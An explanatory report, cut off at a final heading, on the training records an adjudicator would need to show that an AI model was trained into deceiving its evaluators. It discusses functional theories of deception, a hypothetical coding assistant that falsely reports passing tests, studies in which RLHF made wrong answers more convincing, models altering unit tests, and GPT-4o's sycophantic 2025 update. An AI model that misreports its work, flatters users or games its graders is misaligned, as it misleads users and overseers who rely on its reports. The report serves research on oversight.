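# Training records needed to show that an AI model was selected for deceiving its evaluators

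## What a finding of selection for deception would have to show

A selection-history finding is a ruling that training made a kind of output more frequent in an AI model because those outputs misled the people or programs that scored them. The idea comes from biology, where an animal can deceive without intending anything if evolution favoured its behaviour because it creates false impressions. In AI, this replaces the question of what a model intends, on which researchers disagree, with the question of what happened during its training.

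An adjudicator could tell whether a model was selected for deceiving its evaluators only from the developer's records. In this report, "adjudicator" means the court, regulator or treaty body that would decide whether a breach occurred. It is hypothetical, because no court or treaty body yet makes such findings. The developer's records may include human raters' scores, the code of the programs that scored outputs automatically, saved copies of the model, and notes on where the training data came from.

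### How post-training works

Language models begin by learning to predict text. The developer runs a very large body of documents through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. At this stage the model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. The developer then shapes its behaviour with examples and rewards, a stage called post-training.

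To train a model on examples, a developer supplies good answers, and training makes those answers more probable. In training with rewards, software gives the model a prompt and samples several outputs. The outputs differ because the model only gives probabilities for each next word, and the software picks words at random according to those probabilities. An evaluator, which may be a person or a program, scores each output. The software then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable and repeats the process with the next prompt.

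In one common family of methods, the size of the shift depends on how far a score lies from the average for the same prompt. Write x for the prompt, yᵢ for the sampled outputs, sᵢ for their scores and b for the average score. One step then changes the weights θ by

Δθ = η · Σᵢ (sᵢ − b) · ∇ log p(yᵢ | x)

Here p(yᵢ | x) is the probability the model gives to output yᵢ, ∇ marks the direction to move the weights to make that output more probable, and η is a small step size. Outputs with above-average scores become more likely, and those with below-average scores become less likely. The score is the only part of the evaluator's judgment that enters the formula, so a score given by mistake moves the weights exactly as far as the same score given for good reasons.

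Human raters supply labels (a score, or a preference between two outputs) and sometimes a written rationale. People are slow and training needs a great many scores, so developers often train a reward model on the labels to predict how raters would score new outputs. Training then uses these predictions in place of human scores. Christiano and colleagues proposed this arrangement in 2017. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) gives its attraction as the fact that people can often judge how well a task was done even if they could not demonstrate it.

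For coding and other work with tools, the developer builds environments, each of which is a task with its instructions, tools and scoring. The grader is the program or AI model that does the scoring. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, with its score. The developer also periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights at that moment.

### Deception as a matter of function

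The traditional definition of human deception requires the deceiver to deliberately cause someone to believe something the deceiver thinks is false. But biologists also describe some fireflies as deceptive, without supposing that the insects have intentions or beliefs. Females of the genus *Photuris* imitate the flashes that females of another genus, *Photinus*, use to attract mates, and they eat the *Photinus* males that come.

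Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, which *Philosophical Studies* published the following year, offer a definition meant to cover both fireflies and human liars. On their account, a state is deceptive if it has the function of misinforming someone or keeping information from them, and it actually does so. States include signals, camouflage, and flowers whose egg-like markings put off butterflies.

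The definition depends on the word "function", which Artiga and Paternotte use in what philosophers call the etiological sense. In this sense, a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing exists. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Artefacts get their functions from a designer's intention, and biological traits get theirs from natural selection. The firefly's flash has the function of misinforming males because earlier flashes of that kind misinformed males, which benefited the *Photuris* females that produced them.

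Function also separates deception from error. A capuchin monkey that mistakes something harmless for a predator and gives an alarm call misinforms its group but does not deceive it, since alarm calls exist because they were correct often enough. Some capuchins give the same call when there is no predator, to draw dominant animals away from food, which is deception. The two calls may sound identical, so an observer could not tell from a recording of one call whether it was an error or a deception.

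Artiga and Paternotte press the point about history with a thought experiment. Suppose that a sudden mutation makes part of a population start misusing an existing signal. Someone who looked only at the present use of the signal would see a group of deceivers. Artiga and Paternotte see something closer to a collective error, because the misuse did not spread through its effect on those who received the signal. They also answer the worry that deceptive traits never last long enough to acquire a function, given that their victims keep evolving defences. Recent selection is enough, they argue, and a trait need not reach every member of the population. Both answers matter for AI, where training may last weeks and a deceptive output may appear in a small share of cases. The account leaves out harm and benefit altogether, so that white lies count. (Artiga and Paternotte have since published a further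 account, *Deception as Mimicry* (2024), which starts from an analysis of mimicry.)

Krstić (2024), in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, extends the functional view to people who mislead without meaning to. Women in Renaissance Venice put belladonna extract in their eyes to widen their pupils, wanting only to look beautiful. On Krstić's reading, wide pupils attracted men by giving a false impression of sexual arousal, so the practice had the function of misleading even though the women could not have known why it worked. Krstić also relies on a theory of function that covers things that persist as well as things that reproduce, so a connection in the brain can acquire a function through conditioning. This theory suits a trained model better than one based on natural selection, because training strengthens some dispositions and weakens others without the weights reproducing.

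### Reward in place of fitness

Biologists usually have to infer what selection favoured because evolutionary fitness is hard to measure. Kenton and colleagues noticed that AI developers can determine this more easily. They adapt a definition from the biologists Searcy and Nowicki, under which a signal Y is deceptive if the receiver responds to it in a way that benefits the signaller, the response would be appropriate if Y indicated some condition X, and X does not hold. They also count withheld signals, because people expect an AI system to cooperate in a way they would not expect of a rival animal. They suggest defining "benefit" as a higher reward or a lower loss, the error figure that training reduces. Developers design and measure this quantity, so they can check whether a response was beneficial. Under this definition, a false output that brings no benefit is an error rather than deception.

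A released model usually receives no reward for answering a customer, so the disputed output has no benefit of its own. Under the proposal, the benefit comes from past episodes that the output resembles, and someone still has to show how the two are connected. Kenton and colleagues mention the option of defining benefit by the objective that the model's behaviour suggests in unfamiliar situations. But that objective must also be inferred, which reopens the dispute about the model's goals.

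When the evaluator is a program, it is also hard to say what deceiving it would mean, because a program has no beliefs. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey that uses a functional definition close to Kenton's, allows the receiver to be an evaluation system. It gives the example of a model that alters the unit tests, small programs that check whether code works, so that its own code passes. The definition from animal signalling can be adapted to such cases if an output counts as misleading a grader when the task is unfinished but the grader registers a sign of success that its designers meant to stand for a finished task.

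This does not cover all reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the task's designers wanted. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues also cite a boat-racing game in which an agent ran up points without finishing the course. "Deception" seems too broad a term for that case, because the counter recorded the points accurately and the designers had chosen the wrong thing to count.

The features the survey uses to distinguish deception from hallucination are more useful to an adjudicator. Hallucination is false content produced through a lack of knowledge or skill. A deceptive signal becomes more likely as the benefit of sending it grows, it recurs and strengthens in similar situations, and controlled interventions show that it changes what the receiver does. A fabricated reference that happens to please a user once has none of these features.

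### Rival accounts

Other definitions require more than a history of reward. Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, holds that a system capable of deception must at least be able to produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. Thormann, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, explains that Dung credits a system with a goal whenever doing so helps to explain or predict its behaviour. The definition by Ward and colleagues, restated in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), is similar. It uses the words "intentionally" and "believe" but applies them based on behaviour alone.

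Thormann, who issued an extended abstract of the same work as Berger (2026), defines strategic deception by the system's internal states. The system must represent the claim as false, have a desire-like state directed at the other party believing it, and represent its own behaviour as a way to bring that belief about. The definition deliberately excludes conditioned deception, such as an opossum's reflex of playing dead. It also excludes a model that flatters users only because contradicting them led to bad ratings.

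That flattering model is close to the central case of a selection-history finding. The two definitions differ on it partly because they have different purposes. Thormann is concerned with systems that can tailor a falsehood to the listener, which are more dangerous, and an adjudicator who shares that concern would need evidence about a model's internal workings as well as its training. Training records would still count, because Thormann defines the belief-like and desire-like states by their etiological function, meaning that they exist because they were useful in training or because a designer intended them.

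Thormann's best example against looser definitions is a model that learned from internet forums that a seahorse emoji exists. When a user asks whether the emoji exists, the model says yes and links to a forum post, and the user believes it. Thormann calls this an error, even if convincing answers serve the model's goal of pleasing users. Under a selection-history test, this is also an error if the claim came from the forums and no score ever strengthened it. But if raters had repeatedly given such answers high scores because the links convinced them, the answers would count as deceptive, regardless of what the model represented as true. Anyone who finds that result unacceptable has a reason to prefer Thormann's definition.

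Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gives another argument against hasty attributions of deception. Suppose a device tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit to it. A quarter of the time it trades and then denies it, which looks like deceit, although the device did not produce the denial for its effect. Shkolnikov adds that a model may favour misleading answers because its training data or prompt supplied the strategy, and that this is no evidence that the model devised deception on its own. This last point does not count against a finding that a model was selected for deception, because such a finding traces the behaviour to training and leaves open whether the model devised anything.

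A different objection concerns fairness between sender and receiver. The philosopher Brian Skyrms measures the information that a signal m carries about a state q as

I(m, q) = log₂ [ P(q | m) / P(q) ]

On Skyrms's theory, a signal is deceptive if it benefits the sender by raising the probability of something false or lowering the probability of something true. *Deception as Cooperation* (Martínez 2019) takes Skyrms's own example, a game with three equally likely states and partly conflicting interests, and works out a compromise between the players. Under this compromise, one signal is sent 70% of the time in state 1 and 30% of the time in state 2. When the true state is 2, the signal lowers that state's probability from 33% to 30%. The receiver then picks a middling action that earns the sender 10 points instead of 2 and the receiver 8 instead of 10. Under Skyrms's theory this signal is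 deceptive, even though the compromise as a whole treats both players equally.

Martínez does not dispute Skyrms's definition but objects to calling such cases manipulation. Artiga and Paternotte's account is also less vulnerable to such cases, because it requires the false impression to explain why the signal persists, and a signal might persist because the arrangement suits everyone. An adjudicator could conclude that single outputs need to be read against the full pattern of outputs and responses, and that a finding of selection for deception does not by itself show that anyone did wrong.

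### The four elements

If deception is a matter of function, and reward did the selecting, a finding of selection for deception has to show four things: the output was misleading, the evaluator scored it higher because it was misleading, the score changed the model, and the disputed behaviour of the released model results from that change. Any one of these claims can fail while the others hold, and each requires different records.

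| Element | Question for the adjudicator | Records that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading output | Did the output give a false impression? | Full episode logs; gold labels (the best available judgments of whether outputs were correct, made with more time or information than the rater had) |
| Score gained by misleading | Would the evaluator have scored it lower with the truth in view? | Rater labels and rationales; the reward-model version in use; environment and grader code |
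| Change in the model | Did such scores make such outputs more frequent? | Training data in order; training settings; checkpoints before and after |
| Descent | Does the released model's behaviour come from that change? | The chain of checkpoints up to release; provenance of later training data |

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a coding assistant to fix bugs and then run the project's tests. Raters see the fixed code and the assistant's closing message, but not the log of the commands it ran. On one task, the training software samples ten attempts. In four, the assistant runs the tests, they pass, and the message reads "all tests pass". In three, it runs no tests but closes with the same message. In the other three, it runs no tests and the message says so. The raters give 8 out of 10 to every attempt with the message "all tests pass" and 3 out of 10 to every attempt that admits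 no tests were run. Months later, the released assistant tells a customer "all tests pass" about code that nobody had tested, and the customer complains.

**Misleading output.** The command log shows that three of the seven reports of success were misleading, because it contains no test command for those attempts. The tests ran and passed in 40% of all attempts, but in 57% (four in seven) of those that reported success. By Skyrms's measure, the message therefore carries about half a bit of information in favour of the tests having run and passed, which was false in the three attempts with no test command. Most cases will be harder. Where the output is medical advice or a summary of a long document, no log contains the answer, and the adjudicator would need gold labels. Relying on a single output is also risky, as Shkolnikov's coins illustrate, because it may be an accident of sampling.

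**Score gained by misleading.** The same untested code earned 8 points with a false report and 3 with an honest one. That gap suggests that misleading the raters raised the score, but they might have preferred the shorter message or its confident tone. The raters' rationales would help distinguish these explanations, since "tests pass, ready to merge" points to the false impression and "clear and concise" does not. The developer could get stronger evidence by showing the command logs to comparable raters and having them score the attempts again. If the false reports then received 2 points and the other scores didn't change, the average for the task would drop from 6.5 to 4.7, and the false reports would go from 1.5 points above average to 2.7 below it. Under the formula for the weight update, this would mean that training made the false reports more likely when accurate scoring would have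 made them less likely.

A reversal of that kind is the clearest possible evidence for this element. If the false impression had only enlarged a push that would have been upward anyway, the adjudicator would have to decide how much of the score must be due to misleading before the word "because" applies. The element would not be met if the raters had seen the logs and still awarded 8 points, since the false reports would have misled no evaluator. The developer would then have trained the assistant on reports that its raters knew to be false, which might be worse conduct but would not be selection for deceiving evaluators.

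**Change in the model.** Scores do not always affect the model's weights. Developers discard some as unreliable and collect others only to monitor progress. Where the labels are first used to train a reward model, someone must check that it learned the preference in question. Suppose the records show that these scores were used, and the developer tests the checkpoints from before and after this stage on 1,000 tasks whose tests cannot run. The earlier checkpoint falsely reports success on 40 tasks, and the later one on 310. Reward is not needed to explain the 40, because a model that has read a lot of programmers' writing will sometimes produce the phrase anyway. They resemble the sudden mutation in Artiga and Paternotte's thought experiment. Selection can explain only the increase, and other data in the same stage might be responsible for that instead. The developer could test this by repeating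 the stage from the earlier checkpoint with corrected scores. If the resulting model falsely reported success on about 50 tasks, the original scores would account for most of the increase.

**Descent.** The developer may have trained the assistant further, merged it with another model or gone back to an earlier checkpoint between that stage and the release. Suppose a later stage, in which raters could see the logs, cut false reports to 20 in 1,000. The developer then added example answers written by another model, and false reports rose to 200 in 1,000. The customer's false report would look just like the ones the raters had rewarded, but the recent source of the behavior would be the imported examples. On the view that recent selection determines a trait's function, a finding based on the earlier scores would fail.

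Spillover is harder to judge. An assistant rewarded for false test reports might also begin to report falsely that it had made backups, even though training never directly rewarded this. Krstić discusses an analogous case, a snake that plays dead in front of an animal that was never going to eat it, and counts it as deception because the function of playing dead is to mislead. An adjudicator who agreed would still want evidence that the false backup reports developed from the false test reports and had no separate source in the training data.

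### Where such a finding might be used

A finding of selection for deception would be most directly useful under a rule against deceiving those who oversee AI. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, proposed such a rule in Beijing in March 2024. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #13*, 24 experts signed the resulting text, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines. Four concern unapproved self-copying or self-improvement, the pursuit of power, help with weapons of mass destruction, and autonomous cyberattacks. The fifth, on deception, rules out any system that could "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" its likelihood or capability of crossing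 the other four.

That wording concerns what a system can do, not how it became able to do it, so training history would serve as evidence. A record of reward for misleading evaluators would help to show that a false impression was consistent rather than an accident of sampling. The wording covers only a narrow subject, however. The hypothetical coding assistant would not cross the line by falsely reporting the results of ordinary software tests, but it might if the tests measured its own capacity for cyberattacks and the report went to a regulator.

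The signatories also put the burden of proof on developers, who should "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines. A second statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, which followed a meeting in Venice later in 2024, says developers should demonstrate this to domestic authorities. Neither statement is a law or a treaty, and neither defines deception by training history. If a binding rule adopted the same burden of proof, a developer that had discarded its rater labels or early checkpoints would find it harder to prove its case. If the burden were on the accuser instead, the missing records could defeat the complaint.

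## Rater labels and reasons: an experiment in which training made wrong answers more convincing

Human raters' scores are the most direct evidence of whether an output misled its evaluators and gained by doing so. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) collected such scores on a model's outputs from before and after training and compared them with the right answers. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) usually means post-training on scores from raters or a reward model. The result is early and comes from models with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Other researchers have since disputed its cause, but it is still the clearest demonstration of what rater records can establish.

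### Three scores for one answer

An answer in the experiment could have three different scores. The first is whether it is actually correct, which is what a developer cares about. The second is the rating from a person with limited time. The third is the training score, which is used to update the model's weights and usually comes from an automated imitation of human ratings. Wen and colleagues suspected that this imitation would copy people's weaknesses as raters, so a model could raise its training score with answers that only looked right, and those answers would also fool people.

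The researchers needed tasks with known answers. For question answering they used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They kept only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one for each question, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The correct answers (gold labels) came from three to five people who had judged each question without a time limit. For programming they used APPS, a set of coding problems with 34 tests each on average, and counted a program as correct only if it passed every test.

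Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the question-answering model, each with its own reward model. They trained one reward model on people's judgments of answers and arguments for this task, and the other on data from ChatbotArena, a website whose visitors compare answers from two models. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for programming. Raters in a pilot study mostly checked programs by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in APPS. This score's correlation with the human ratings was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters.

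Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, rated the question answering, and 10 computer science and engineering students rated the programming. They judged outputs on 250 questions for each task, with three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. They could read the passage, or run the program on their own tests. They did not know whether an output came from before or after training, and nobody judged the same question twice. Each rater chose a confidence of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% that the output was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval. For question answering, raters earned $3 for each correct verdict and $1.50 for each wrong one.

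### Approval rose and correctness did not

Approval rose in all three versions of the experiment, while correctness barely moved.

| Training score | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
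| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise does not come from a change in which questions it failed.

The raters' comments help explain the rise. Before training, the question-answering model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent, sometimes starting with one answer and ending with the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and included invented evidence. One rater who had read a made-up set of economic statistics wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." In programming, the trained model wrote tangled code that raters found hard to read, so they relied on their own tests, which the code often passed. One such program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS.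 The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the APPS tests but failed the rater's first test.

Wen and colleagues also checked whether a few gullible or lazy raters could account for the results. Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of the raters in the three versions. Raters of answers used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and raters of programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training).

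The study differs from the hypothetical coding assistant in that none of these human ratings were used in training. The models were trained against two reward models and a pair of tests, and people judged the results afterwards. So the ratings show directly that wrong answers became more convincing to people. The claim that training favoured those answers *because* they were convincing is an inference from the similarity between the training scores and human judgment, and it needs further support.

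### The control run and a dispute over the cause

Any further training might make a model more fluent, and fluent errors are harder to spot. To test this, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with true correctness as the score and had people rate the outputs on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose this time, approval rose slightly or fell, and approval of wrong outputs grew much less than under the imperfect scores. Only the score had changed, so this result is evidence against the idea that further training in itself made the errors persuasive.

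This control works better for programming than for question answering. Both programming scores came from tests, and they differed in how many tests a program had to pass. In question answering, the control rewarded the chosen answer and ignored the argument, so it gave the model no incentive to argue well. The model's explanations were unconvincing, and raters often chose "unsure". The persuasive arguments in the main experiment may therefore have arisen because the evaluator could not spot errors, or they might have arisen under any reward for good arguments.

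In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll explain that they planned to build on the experiment but came to doubt it. The published code showed that neither reward model received the passage, and that the software cut each passage to about 480 tokens before giving it to the model in training. Without enough information to settle a question, a model can do little except guess and sound sure. When they asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, it judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened ones no longer contained enough information.

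Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the model and the general reward model, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and reward no longer rose while correctness fell. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but the old pattern did not return, so missing text does not fully explain it. They tested only this one version and did not repeat the human ratings. In the programming task, they found that the software had cut off about 35% of the prompts, but they did not repeat that training. Wen and colleagues told them that the information was limited by design, because human raters also work with limited information.

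An adjudicator ruling on Wen's own models would not need to decide whether the passages were shortened by mistake or by choice. A reward model that was not given the passage can reward little except how an argument sounds, which makes selection for convincing falsehoods more plausible here. The criticism casts more doubt on the claim that ordinary training has the same effect, and on the size of the effect. It also shows why training records should include what the evaluator received. Wen and colleagues did not mention the missing passages in their paper, and the critics discovered the omission only by reading the code.

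Later evidence is mixed. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF more than 80% of a model's responses earned the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%, while all four kinds of misleading language it measured became more common, including paltering (misleading someone with true statements). *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) examined faking, in which a model appears to go along with a harmful request but supplies useless content. Across six public checkpoints, models trained on preferences did not fake significantly more often than models trained only on examples. A comparison of six checkpoints could easily miss a moderate difference, and faking is a different behaviour from defending a wrong answer. Still, the result is a reason not to presume that preference training always increases deception.

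### The records behind the finding

Wen and colleagues could draw their conclusions because they had kept, or could produce, seven kinds of record.

| Record | What nobody could prove without it |
|---|---|
| Each rater's own label | That most raters made more errors, and not just a few gullible ones |
| What the rater saw | That the rater had the means to notice the error |
| Time allowed and time spent | That raters had not simply put in less effort after training |
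| Confidence | That raters believed the wrong answer and were not guessing |
| Written reason | Which feature of the output persuaded the rater |
| Gold label | That the approved answer was wrong |
| Outputs from before and after training | That approval of wrong answers had risen |

Two of these can be produced afterward. A developer that kept the earlier checkpoint can generate new outputs from it, and experts can produce gold labels years later from the original question, source material and output. The other five exist only if someone recorded them at the time.

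Wen and colleagues tried to get around this problem with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had used one to detect flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, and it scored 99.3% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. On the models from this experiment, the probe did little better than guessing.

Gold re-labelling need not cover the whole training set. Wen's study compared wrong outputs using a balanced sample of 200 questions, which gave roughly 100 wrong outputs from each model. Even at that size, a rise from 41% to 65% is about three and a half times the typical chance variation. Re-labelling would be more trustworthy if several experts judged each output without knowing its original score or which checkpoint it came from. They should have whatever would expose an error, such as the command log in the case of the coding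 assistant. Where the experts disagree, the adjudicator could calculate the result with and without the disputed outputs.

### What written reasons can and cannot prove

Some developers publish individual scores with reasons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA with 40,476 comparisons between pairs of model responses. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from the first response being much better to the second being much better, each giving a reason of 10 to 50 words.

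The sample records in the public description of NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3* dataset show why it is useful to record a rater's reasons. In one record, a rater compared two programs for scrambling text and gave one the strongest possible preference because it "accurately and thoroughly followed the instruction". In a separate set of comments on the same program, one person wrote that it inserted the wrong letter, while another called it correct and the instruction ambiguous. The rater's reason shows that a belief about correctness drove the score, which the score alone would not show. Checking that belief would require a gold label, which the sample records lack. They also omit a code for the rater, the rater's confidence and the time spent.

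But people do not always know why they chose as they did. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare pairs of AI responses and then explain their choices on a separate page. In 200 cases, the page secretly showed the response they had rejected as the one they had picked. They failed to notice 91% of the time. One person had chosen an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then saw the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate". People took as long to write reasons for swapped choices as for real ones, and the reasons were about the same length.

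A written reason is therefore weak evidence about any single score. The evidence is stronger when many raters independently mention the same false impression, or when a rater cites a detail found in only one of the two responses. Some of Wu's participants who missed the swap still gave reasons that matched their original choice, so comparing reasons with responses can reveal a wrong label.

The usual check on a reward model would not catch such errors. Wu reversed 10% of the labels in a public dataset, and the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Wu had to reverse between a sixth and a third of the labels to halve the gap between the model's scores for preferred and rejected responses. Wu also describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset that took its ratings from GPT-4. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples,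 and people found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release. A developer that kept its reward model's accuracy figures but discarded the raw labels could not rule out a similar fault.

### How much misleading is a breach

Before RLHF, the raters in Wen's study already approved between 30% and 47% of wrong outputs, although they earned more for correct judgments. All raters make mistakes, so if a single rewarded falsehood were a breach, every developer that trains on human ratings would be in breach. An adjudicator therefore has to decide how much rewarded falsehood counts as a breach.

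A fixed ceiling on rater error would be simple, but it would favour developers who train on easy questions, because error rates depend on the difficulty of the material. A rule that raters may approve no more than 10% of wrong outputs, for example, would be easier to meet on easy questions. A ceiling would also treat random slips the same as a consistent preference for a certain kind of falsehood, although only a consistent preference pushes the model in one direction.

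Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a result that suggests a better test. They study sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief, but their mathematics applies to any behaviour. Let p be the share of misleading outputs before training, r the reward for an output, and β the strength of training. Under an idealised form of RLHF, the share of misleading outputs changes by

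p (1 − p) (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the misleading outputs, m₀ is the same average over the other outputs, and Z is the average over all of them. Everything in the formula except the difference m₁ − m₀ is positive, so misleading outputs become more common exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀.

In the hypothetical coding assistant example, raters gave 8 points to reports of success, whether true or false, and 3 to honest admissions of failure. With β at 0.1, the share of false reports would rise from 30% to 34%. If raters had seen the command logs and given false reports 2 points, the share would instead fall to 22%. Random rating mistakes that affected true and false reports equally would weaken the signal without favouring false reports.

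A threshold could therefore depend on how much more reward misleading outputs received than honest outputs to the same prompts, and on whether gold labels would remove or reverse that gap. The rule would probably need a minimum gap, since with enough data even a trivial difference is detectable. Shapira and colleagues show that under strong training a few misleading outputs with extremely high scores can outweigh a lower average, so the adjudicator would need the full range of scores. The adjudicator would also need the raters' reasons and a second rating, because the gap alone can't distinguish raters who were fooled from raters who knowingly preferred a flattering answer.

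The outcome may depend on which raters are included. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, which reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A finding of breach that holds without such raters is much more reliable than one that depends on them. This check requires each rater's labels, so it can't be run on averaged scores.

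Even a clear gap in the labels is not enough to tell how the model turned out. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) simulated raters who chose a lie over the truth about 73% of the time if a lie detector had missed it, and 5% of the time if the detector had flagged it. They trained models with 1 to 8 billion weights on these labels. When the training method had the model generate new outputs during training, some models deceived in over 85% of their responses. The same method produced honest models when the detector was more accurate or the penalty for drifting from the starting model was stronger. With a method that learns only from a fixed set of responses, deception stayed below 25% at realistic detector accuracy. If a lie detector influences the labels, the record should include its result for each output.

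### Rater privacy and labels held by contractors

Much of this evidence is about people who may not work for the developer. For example, more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions contributed to HelpSteer3. Two contractors, Scale AI and Translated, recruited and managed the raters and obtained their consent to use their data for training models. That consent does not clearly cover letting a court examine the raters' mistakes.

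An adjudicator rarely needs raters' names. A random code for each rater shows which labels came from the same person, which is enough to find inconsistent raters or check whether errors rose for most of them. The contractor or an independent custodian could keep the list matching codes to names and open it only if someone alleges that the raters were invented. Other details can still identify people. Some countries supplied less than 0.05% of the HelpSteer3 raters in a category, or at most three people, so a label listing a rater's country and profession might identify one person. Written reasons can also contain personal details, which someone would have to remove before disclosure while keeping the original under seal.

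Contractors may also hold records that the developer has never seen, including their instructions to raters, time logs, and the names of people they dismissed. These records can change how an adjudicator interprets the scores. Wang and colleagues noticed that Scale AI's raters tended to express strong preferences and Translated's raters mild ones, and suggested that the contractors' training might be one cause. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for question answering and kept 35, dropping those with very low accuracy, especially if they agreed blindly with the model. If a contractor did no such screening, the developer might have trained its model on the scores of people who approved everything.

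Cleaning the data can also remove evidence. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues kept the three scores that agreed most on each comparison, and left out comparisons on which even those three differed widely. This is sensible for training a reward model, but suppose four raters prefer a broken program because it looks complete, and a fifth runs it and strongly prefers the alternative. The fifth score would be dropped, although it is the best sign that the other four were misled. A developer can easily keep the discarded scores in a separate file, and its contract can require the contractor to do the same. If the contractor deletes its files when the project ends, the developer may have the scores but no way to show who gave them or under what instructions.

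## Reward-model versions: the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025

Developers usually use rater labels to train a reward model, which then scores the AI model's outputs in training. They may go through several versions of the reward model and combine its scores with scores from other sources. An adjudicator who had every label would therefore still need to know which version scored the outputs and how much its scores counted. The best-known example of a change in this mix is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered people.

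### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI gave its first explanation on 29 April, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" while trying to improve the model's default personality, and that the model had drifted towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. It explains that OpenAI scores outputs in training with several reward signals at once. These signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The choice of signals and their relative weights shape the resulting model.

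The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the users' clicks had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. It said that changes to the model's memory of past conversations and the use of fresher data may also have contributed.

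Before release, the updated model generally did well on fixed sets of test questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users, and the people who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI decided to release the update based on the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

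The A/B test was a weak check on this change. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among the things such tests measure, so the company was partly testing the model on the same kind of approval it had just trained the model to get.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, add details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions with slightly different recipes. The one they released, called HH internally, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. Afterwards, OpenAI's teams concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI then restored GG, a version from late March. But chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic,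 and GG was one of them. An adjudicator who compared HH only with GG might therefore underestimate how far training had changed the model.

### What OpenAI left out

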